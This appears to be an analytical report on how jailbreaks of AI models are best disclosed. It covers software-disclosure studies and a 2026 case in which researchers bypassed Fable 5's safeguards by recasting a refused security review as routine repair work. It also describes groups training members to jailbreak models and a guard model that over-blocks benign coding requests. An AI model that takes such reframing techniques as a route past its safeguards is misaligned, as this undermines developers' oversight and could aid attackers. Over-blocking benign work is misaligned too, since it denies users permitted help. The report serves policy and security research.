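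Armies keep minefield maps secret because publishing one would help the enemy a great deal, while the army that laid the mines would learn almost nothing. Publishing open-source code helps defenders a lot and attackers little if attackers would have found the flaws anyway and outside programmers fix them. Some disclosures help both sides a lot, so defenders need a way to inform each other without informing attackers. Others help neither side much, usually because everyone already has the information.

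Swire thinks secrecy protects less in computing than in war, mainly because attackers can easily try again. A hidden trap works best on the first person who encounters it, but a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times and learn from each attempt. People can probe a hosted chatbot's guard model in much the same way, although the developer can watch them do it.

In Swire's model, disclosure does the most good when many separate people have to act and nobody can reach them privately or order them to do it. A hosted chatbot is like an army, where disclosure helps less, because only its developer has to act. Disclosure is much more useful for an open-weight guard model that hundreds of businesses run for themselves.

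The model depends on estimating how much attackers will learn, which is hard. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) warned that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions, and that outsiders cannot tell how well attackers share information among themselves. In reply, Swire agreed that the estimate is difficult. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected more bluntly to Swire's comparison of computers with the physical world, because people notice when somebody steals a chair but often don't know when somebody has hacked them. Developers of AI safeguards have this problem too, because a successful jailbreak is one that the guard model failed to flag.

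### Why AI research may differ from software

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, because it feared that people would use the program to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It described its gradual release of the model as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also borrowed from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile.

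*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that both sides relied on conditions that hold for software but may not hold for AI. Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Many other weaknesses are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

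Publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to use the information but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe describe these attackers as being in the "Goldilocks zone". The size of the zone depends on what the researcher releases. A ready-made attack program, or something close to one such as a working jailbreak prompt, extends it to people with very little skill, whereas a theoretical insight mostly helps experts who had not thought of it.

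The idea of the zone weakens a common defence of publication, that attackers already know what is being published. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that researchers who say this tend to be thinking of the most capable attackers, such as governments, when many others have less talent and computing power. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right for a disclosure norm, because if every researcher expects the others to publish, they will all publish.

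Information meant for defenders can help attackers too. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector for them. When the team discarded the articles the detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Someone with a copy of a guard model could screen jailbreak prompts in the same way before sending any to the real chatbot.

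Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with a risk of misuse will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. This reason applies only weakly to a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the developer can at least retrain the guard model. It applies better to open-weight models, because nobody can restore their safeguards once a user has removed them.

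They also leave out the benefits of openness that are unrelated to preventing misuse, such as holding AI companies to account. Secrecy could therefore be the wrong choice even when it is safer, as is probably the case for most blocklists.

Both frameworks depend on much the same variables: whether attackers already have the information, how fast each side can use it, and whether a fix exists and reaches the people who need it.

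### Attacks on software before and after disclosure

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for such attacks in records that the owners of 11 million Windows computers had agreed to share with the antivirus company Symantec. They identified malicious files that exploited flaws since made public, then searched the records for the earliest copy of each file. If somebody had downloaded a copy before the flaw became public, attackers had known about the flaw before its disclosure.

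*Before We Knew It*, a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure. In 11 of these cases, nobody had previously known about the early attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest for 30 months. Both figures may be too low, because the records began only in February 2008.

Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Both sides of the debate can use these results, since secrecy left some victims unknowingly exposed for most of a year, while disclosure turned mostly small, targeted attacks into mass ones. More attacks do not necessarily mean more damage, however, because disclosure also leads to patches and antivirus updates that block many of them. The study also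 cannot be used to estimate how often attackers find secret flaws, because it included only flaws that attackers had found.

In a smaller study, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) compared flaws before and after publication more carefully. They used 14 honeypots, computers that researchers put online only to observe attacks, and counted attacks on 328 flaws during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. To account for general changes in the number of attacks, they compared newly published flaws with flaws that were still secret.

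Publication added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day. The estimate is rough, and the true figure is plausibly between 0.1 and 1.4, but publication also increased attacks in the study's other analyses. The effect of patches is less clear. In the simple comparison, a patch for a published flaw cut attacks by 0.48 a day. In a regression that ignored how long ago the patch came out, patched flaws attracted 0.17 more attacks a day than published flaws without a patch. When the regression accounted for the passage of time, patches again reduced attacks.

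A patch might attract attackers by showing them where the flaw is. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after publication when there was one. A repair to a hosted AI safeguard does not reveal the flaw to attackers in this way.

The honeypots also recorded attacks that publication can't explain. In about a quarter of the cases in which Arora and colleagues saw a flaw attacked during one of the nine periods, the flaw was still secret.

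*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full disclosure with a more limited kind, which neither of the other two studies did. It found that full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. This is the most direct evidence that the way researchers publish matters, and it supports holding back details.

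Attackers have long moved quickly once a flaw is public. Bilge and Dumitras found that 42% of the flaws attackers exploited only after disclosure were exploited within 30 days. Recent data suggest that some attackers don't wait for disclosure. The security company GreyNoise recorded 104 surges of traffic aimed at network equipment over 103 days, and 68 of them came before the equipment's maker disclosed a flaw. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* puts the median gap between surge and disclosure at 11 days.

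A surge is weaker evidence than an attack, because people may only be looking for internet-connected devices. Equipment makers also disclose flaws often, so some surges would precede a disclosure by chance, although GreyNoise's statistical tests indicated that chance could not explain the whole pattern. If some of the surges came from people who already knew about the flaw, the embargo kept the information from defenders while attackers prepared.

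### How often two people find the same flaw

An embargo protects the public only while attackers fail to find the flaw for themselves. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated the chance that they will find it by counting how often two separate parties reported the same flaw. The study covered more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7% had a second discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, and for both, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

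These rates are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once it is public, so later discoveries of it aren't counted. The rates also reflect only people who report flaws, and attackers may look for different ones.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied flaws that their finders had mostly kept secret. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had obtained records of more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. Outsiders found and disclosed only about 0.9% of the flaws in a typical 90-day period and 5.8% in a typical year, but 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public.

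The group may have used unusual methods and looked for flaws that others did not, which would explain part of the difference. RAND also could not see flaws that another secretive group had found and kept. RAND's figures work out to about 0.1% a week, compared with about 3% a week during the first month for the Android figures.

Both studies predate AI that could search code well. Herr and colleagues noted that when a search tool is widely available, malicious people are more likely to be using it too. That tool may now be a language model, so current rates of rediscovery are probably higher, perhaps much higher. This is also Project Zero's reason for shortening its deadlines.

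### Jailbreaks in real use

The evidence that dangerous people use jailbreaks is mostly second-hand. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with repairing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

If the report is accurate, the trainees are good examples of people in the Goldilocks zone, since they can use a technique once somebody teaches it to them. But it is unclear from the report whether the techniques came from public posts, or whether the answers were any better than an ordinary manual. The same is unclear in the case of the Russian-speaking seller who built an attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Armed groups and criminals evidently want jailbreaks, but it is much less certain that they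 depend on researchers to publish them.

Published techniques can stay useful for a long time, as the Inception jailbreak did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them combined simple, already public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

Leaving the code out of a paper also gives less protection than it used to. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable tests. For 8 of the 30 papers, the system had only the text to work from.

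The large number of jailbreaks affects how to interpret rediscovery rates. Ablon and Bogart suggest that two groups might rarely find the same software flaw either because flaws are very hard to find or because there are so many. If a model has hundreds of jailbreaks, any particular one may stay secret for years while attackers easily find others. Publishing one would then do less harm, and fixing it less good. If a model has few jailbreaks, publishing one could matter a great deal.

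### An example with a fix

A calculation with invented figures shows how these variables interact. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding and using a secret flaw, and a 50% chance each week of using a public one. The developer takes six weeks to fix a privately reported flaw and two weeks to fix a public one.

With private reporting, attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting the flaw each week and the fix takes six weeks, so the chance that they exploit it before the fix is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. With publication, they have a 50% chance each week and the fix takes two weeks, so the chance is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. Publication makes the developer three times as fast but leaves the public much worse off.

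If attackers instead have a 30% chance each week of finding the secret flaw, the risk under private reporting rises to 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%, and publication becomes the safer choice. The two policies carry equal risk when the weekly chance is about 21%, or 60% over a month.

The software studies found much lower rates. At 3% a week, the risk under private reporting would be about 17%, and at 0.1% it would be under 1%. A slow developer raises the risk only gradually. At 1% a week, a privately reported flaw would have to go unfixed for about 138 weeks before the risk reached 75%, and at 3% a week it would take about 46. A company's slowness is therefore a good reason to set a deadline, but not to publish on the first day.

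The assumed 50% for a public flaw fits jailbreaks better than software flaws. The group in RAND's study took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a software flaw, although it built nearly a third of its exploits within a week. A researcher who described such a flaw without exploit code would have given the vendor a head start on attackers. AI has probably shortened that head start considerably, and a jailbreak prompt that anyone can paste gives the vendor none.

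The example also treats one attacker and a thousand attackers as equally bad. Suppose a few attackers who found the flaw in secret would harm 100 people, while the crowd that learned of it from a public post would harm 10,000. Even with the 30% rate of rediscovery, the expected number of victims is 88 under private reporting and 7,500 under publication. For fraud or ordinary hacking, the number of attackers may therefore matter more than the chance that somebody attacks. For a jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon, a single attacker could be enough.

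The difference between the policies is smaller if attackers can find other jailbreaks. If they have a 10% chance each week of finding another one that works just as well, the chance that they get at least one of the two within six weeks is 50% with private reporting and 87% with publication. That gap is still large, but it is about half what it was without the other jailbreak.

### An example without a fix

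If no fix exists, publication can't bring one sooner and only affects how soon attackers get the flaw. With the original figures, attackers have an even chance of using a public flaw within one week and of finding a secret one within 69 weeks. A developer might replace a hosted model after about 26 weeks. Over that time, the risk is 23% if the researcher keeps the flaw secret and close to 100% if the researcher publishes it.

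If attackers have a 30% chance of finding the secret flaw each week, they have about an even chance of finding it within two weeks, so withholding it gains the public roughly one week.

Copies of an open-weight model can stay in use for many years, so withholding details of a flaw delays misuse more than it prevents it. Even if attackers have only a 1% chance of finding the flaw each week, they have a 93% chance of finding it within five years. The delay is useful if people can strengthen other defences in the meantime, such as DNA order screening.

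Businesses that rely on the model would still benefit from an announcement that the flaw exists, even without the method. But the announcement may help attackers a little by indicating where to look. Suppose it raises their weekly chance of finding the flaw from 1% to 3%. If it also leads a slow developer to finish a fix in four weeks instead of 26, the chance that attackers find the flaw before it is fixed falls from 23% to 11%. If no fix is possible, their chance of finding it within 26 weeks rises from 23% to 55%.

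A vague announcement probably has a much smaller effect than this, but one that names the failing part of the safeguard could have a larger one. Researchers should therefore be more careful about what they announce when no fix is likely.

### What developers could measure

The rate of rediscovery matters most in these calculations, and developers of hosted models are well placed to measure it. Bilge and Dumitras learned about a flaw and then searched old records for signs of it. A developer that receives a jailbreak report could likewise search its stored conversations for earlier uses of the jailbreak by other people. Anthropic keeps 30 days of data from Fable 5 users, which would be enough to detect recent use.

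After a jailbreak is reported privately, the developer could watch for new users of it until the fix is ready. If other people independently start using 20 of 100 privately reported jailbreaks within four weeks, the weekly rediscovery rate is a little over 5%. Some of those people will be researchers, so the rate for attackers would be lower. Bug bounty organisers could provide a second estimate by publishing how often two participants report the same jailbreak. If weekly rates were a few per cent, private reporting would usually be the safer policy. If they were above 20%, an embargo would make sense only if developers fixed jailbreaks within days.

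Developers could also count how many accounts try a jailbreak each day after somebody publishes it, and how many succeed. The count would replace the invented 50% with a measured one and show whether a published prompt attracts a handful of curious people or thousands of users. Developers should do the same for jailbreaks that researchers described only in outline, because comparing them with fully published ones would indicate how much protection the missing details gave.

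An experiment could test the effect of those details more cleanly. Researchers could set up a guard model that blocks a harmless subject, such as soup recipes, and find a jailbreak for it. They would give one group of volunteers the working prompt, a second group a general description of the method, a third only the news that a jailbreak exists, and a fourth nothing. If the second group were hardly more successful at jailbreaking the model after a week than the fourth, researchers could publish such descriptions with little worry. The volunteers should include people with no experience of jailbreaking and should be free to use AI tools, as real attackers would.

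The choice between coordinated disclosure and withholding also depends on how likely a fix is. Public records of repairs would show this for hosted models. Nobody has logs of what people do with their own copies of open-weight models, so experiments with volunteers may be the best available evidence there.

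## Who judges how serious a flaw is: the Fable 5 recall of June 2026

Whether to publish, report or withhold a flaw depends heavily on how dangerous it is, and the people involved may disagree about the danger. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious it was that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The government thought the flaw serious enough to impose export controls, which are legal limits on giving technology to foreigners. Anthropic thought it was trivial, but had to take two models offline for everyone.

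### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had found the bypass by Thursday, 11 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next, mostly from unnamed sources. That day, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reports that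 at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 pm it had switched both models off.

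Anthropic had technical staff in Washington by Sunday, but the talks stalled on Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### When Anthropic heard about the bypass

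Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic, apparently before Jassy spoke to any officials. Three days earlier, Kahn (2026) had reported in *‘Fix this code’* that it was still unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Neither article gives a date for the contact, nor does Anthropic's own timeline. Amazon must have made contact before the night of 12 June, when Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* mentioned a report that Anthropic had reviewed and believed was the basis of the order.

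Anthropic therefore had at most two days' notice before Amazon told the government, and at most three before it lost the models. Project Zero allows seven days even for flaws that attackers are already using.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said that the government had called at 1 pm, given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. The official's account implies that Anthropic refused a chance to act, whereas the source's implies that the company had to decide almost immediately and without evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials could have spent hours describing a danger without showing any evidence of it. Anthropic said publicly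 that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not specify the concern.

Amazon has said little about its part. Its spokesperson told GeekWire that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. The statement suggests that officials asked for Amazon's opinion, but sources familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the subject himself.

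### What the bypass produced

Amazon's report remained private, so most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the security expert Anthropic asked to review it. Moussouris co-wrote the two international standards on handling software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told *The Atlantic*, in an article that Willison quoted, that Anthropic was not paying her.

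Moussouris explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security, that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to do this work, and that any attempt to stop it would make the model worse for them.

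Anthropic's description grew a little more serious. On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that people familiar with Amazon's concerns considered such demonstrations the central issue.

These accounts can be reconciled. To check that a patch works, a defender may have to run a script that attempts the attack the patch should stop. An attacker could run the same script against somebody who hasn't installed the patch. Moussouris is right that the requests were normal defensive work, but the answers could still have been dangerous. That depends on whether attackers could easily have got the same help elsewhere.

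In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Andrew Morris, the founder of GreyNoise, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the information in Amazon's report was "still a long way from dangerous", according to GeekWire.

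However, these tests cover only the examples in Amazon's report, and researchers have good reason to choose easy examples to demonstrate a bypass without creating a new weapon. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which can find previously unknown flaws and combine them into complete attacks. The same bypass might have produced more on harder code, where Haiku would have failed.

A more informative test would use, say, 50 difficult flaws that no model has seen. If Fable 5 found 30 with the bypass and the best freely available model found 28, the bypass would give attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. If the other model found only five, the government would have been right to worry. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it published don't test this directly.

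### Why the government acted

Officials seem to have cared less about these answers than about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. Another source said that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

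This view has some merit. Added safeguards were the only difference between a model that Anthropic sold to the public and one it considered too dangerous to sell. A small flaw in them was a reason to look for larger ones, and a company that dismisses the first report may be slow to look.

But press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan say that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and no developer can provide those. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that in the same month Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything.

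Nearly 150 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

The order probably had other reasons besides the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Earlier in the year, the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

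Even the choice of reviewer became a political issue. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Her politics don't affect whether Haiku can write the same code, and anyone with the report could have tested that.

### A repair that both sides could accept

Anthropic trained a new guard model to recognise the technique and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, users may get information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this.

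The new guard model also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic's published rules class as benign. Anthropic acknowledged the increase without giving a number. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that she had predicted this. She had, however, been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique. She also expects other American developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards so that the government does not single them out.

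It is hard to tell how much the repair improved safety. When the guard model blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Someone trying the technique today may therefore get much the same answer from the older model. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the repair mostly inconvenienced programmers. But the repair closed a real gap if the technique could have drawn out more of Mythos's abilities, which Opus 4.8 doesn't have.

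### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. It began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that use Mythos for defence. The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

In the draft that Anthropic published, assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

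- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
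- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level: informational (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level at their discretion but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack (CJS-4) and a database attack found in common tutorials (CJS-0).

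An invented example shows how much publication can change the level. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gives experienced hackers moderate help with several kinds of attack and usually works by the second try. Assume also that every axis runs from 0 to 4 and each level covers four points, so totals of 5 to 8 are medium and 9 to 12 are high.

| Axis | Researcher tells only the developer | Researcher posts it online |
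|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 11 |
| Level | Medium (CJS-2) | High (CJS-3) |

The higher grade is reasonable, since more people can now use the jailbreak. But it also gives a researcher a reason to publish if the developer does little about a medium jailbreak, because posting it online raises its grade to high. Developers could reduce this incentive by promising to fix medium jailbreaks quickly too. Anthropic has promised to start deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, and to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For other jailbreaks, it proposes only to match its response to the severity level.

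The draft is also ambiguous about jailbreaks that are easy to find but not yet public. A technique so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. Some jailbreaks fit both descriptions, and Amazon's may have been one, since it was simple and private. The higher score is safer, because other people can find the same technique even if the reporter keeps it confidential. The jailbreak in the table would have been rated high from the start if it had been that easy to find.

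The scale would not have settled the argument in June. On Anthropic's view, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, so its capability gain was zero and it was CJS-0. Officials who thought it opened up part of Mythos would have scored it high on the same axis. But with the scale, both sides could have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, which testers can measure. Testers would need to repeat the measurement from time to time, because a jailbreak loses its capability gain once ordinary models can provide the same help.

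Resilient Cyber warns against relying on such a score alone. CVSS does not measure whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system, and CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. Similarly, none of the CJS scale's four axes measures what the model has access to, even though a jailbreak of an AI agent that can change a company's live systems is much more dangerous than the same jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot.

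### Companies that grade themselves

Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies drafting the scale make or sell the models it will be used to grade. It would prefer an open body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author has a stake in this suggestion as a founding member of the scoring project, but the objection is sound.

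A later proposal has much the same problem. On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating considers how much capability a jailbreak adds, how widely it applies and how easily people can deploy it. A shared scale is better than a different one at each company, but it doesn't stop a company from underrating flaws in its own safeguards.

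The comparison with other models is the part of the CJS scale where it is easiest to understate a jailbreak's severity. A developer that wants a low grade can test the jailbreak on easy tasks, where weaker models do just as well. An outside body should therefore choose the tasks and run the comparison, and the person who reported the jailbreak should be able to see and contest the result.

Outsiders can already do some of this without a company's permission. In July Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for less than $300. This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards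 are strong, and it comes from people who have publicly criticised how the company handles jailbreak reports. But passing these tests doesn't prove that safeguards are secure, since the UK AI Security Institute had quickly broken GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that AI companies "oversee themselves" and would have the government set the scale instead. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of hazard and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would then check the companies from the inside.

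Published government levels would have helped in June, because Anthropic could have known in advance what would trigger a recall. But the recall also shows a risk of this approach. Although the government overruled a company that was grading itself, most of the outside experts who commented thought the government was wrong. Governments also have interests of their own, and this one was already quarrelling with the company. Whoever sets the levels, the test results should be open to challenge before anyone acts on them.

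### New places to send a report

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praised the programme's open terms, but it covers only one model and one kind of danger. A month later, they still thought that researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. The programme would probably not have changed what happened in June, because Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and could contact the company directly.

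The government is also building a channel. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the recall, set up a clearinghouse through which federal agencies share information about cybersecurity flaws. Axios expects it to sort reports of jailbreaks too, but notes doubts about whether the administration has enough experts left after several departures. Anthropic has agreed to take part. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them, and give the government early access to its most capable models.

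Unlike the independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, this one is run by a government that can also take a model off the market. Researchers may hesitate to send it reports that could lead to a ban that hurts millions of ordinary users. Pliny gave fear of bans as one reason for withholding a jailbreak in July. It would help if the clearinghouse had to show the developer the evidence and allow, say, two days for a reply before any official restricted a model, unless an attack was already under way.

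### Telling a government early

There are good reasons to tell a government about a dangerous jailbreak before everyone agrees on the facts. A developer has a motive to understate the problem, and reaching agreement could take weeks. Officials can also warn banks and power companies, which a developer may be unable or unwilling to do. The Microsoft team that found the gap in DNA screening told officials early, which led to a quiet and fairly quick repair.

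That team also brought in the people who could fix the problem and had them test it. In June, senior officials seem to have heard the news largely through phone calls from executives, before anyone had agreed on how the bypass compared with what other models could do. Phone calls are a poor way to explain the difference between a model that helps patch known flaws and one that opens up Mythos.

A company in Amazon's position should send the same written report to the developer and the government at the same time. The company should include results from weaker models and say what it wants officials to do, even if that is only to watch for attacks. Moussouris writes that Amazon's researchers tried their prompts on Mythos and an Opus model as well as Fable 5, so they may already have had some of those results.

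Coordinated disclosure usually assumes that the recipient of a private report will either fix the flaw or ignore it, but a government can also cut off access to the product. Amazon's report led to controls that cut off a model Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, although nobody had published Amazon's method when the controls took effect. Anyone who reports a flaw to a government should consider that possibility, as they would consider misuse before publishing.

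One case is not enough to conclude that governments overreact to jailbreak reports. This government already distrusted Anthropic, several other firms had called with concerns of their own, and officials might have treated a different developer more gently. The case also doesn't show whether Anthropic would have blocked the technique without pressure, or whether anyone would have misused it if Fable 5 had stayed online. People outside government rarely hear about reports that officials handle quietly, so the cases they know about are likely to be those that went badly. The new clearinghouse could correct this by publishing, after a delay, how many jailbreak reports it received and what officials did about each one.

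## What contracts and law let researchers publish

People who join a bug bounty or work inside an AI company usually accept confidentiality terms before they find any flaws, and those terms can take away their choice of how to handle what they find. Researchers who sign no such agreement are freer to publish, but have less protection if the company objects to how they found a flaw.

### Bounties for biological and chemical risks

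OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks that could help somebody build a weapon, and both choose who may take part. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological risks into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement what the agreement covers, but the terms of the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

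Anthropic's programme covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic (2025) said the programme was invite-only so that staff could answer submissions promptly, though experienced testers could apply for an invitation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a rule that forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent.

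| | OpenAI's bounty | Anthropic's bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Applicants whom OpenAI vets and accepts | People whom Anthropic invites |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $25,000 (2025 terms) |
| What stays secret | Prompts, answers, findings and communications (April 2026 terms) | Any jailbreak or vulnerability |
| After a fix | No stated end to the secrecy | Still secret without Anthropic's consent |
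| Telling other developers or governments | No stated exception | No stated exception |

The last row matters most for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a participant may report such a jailbreak to a second developer. The company that received the report can pass it on, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But outsiders can't see how often they do.

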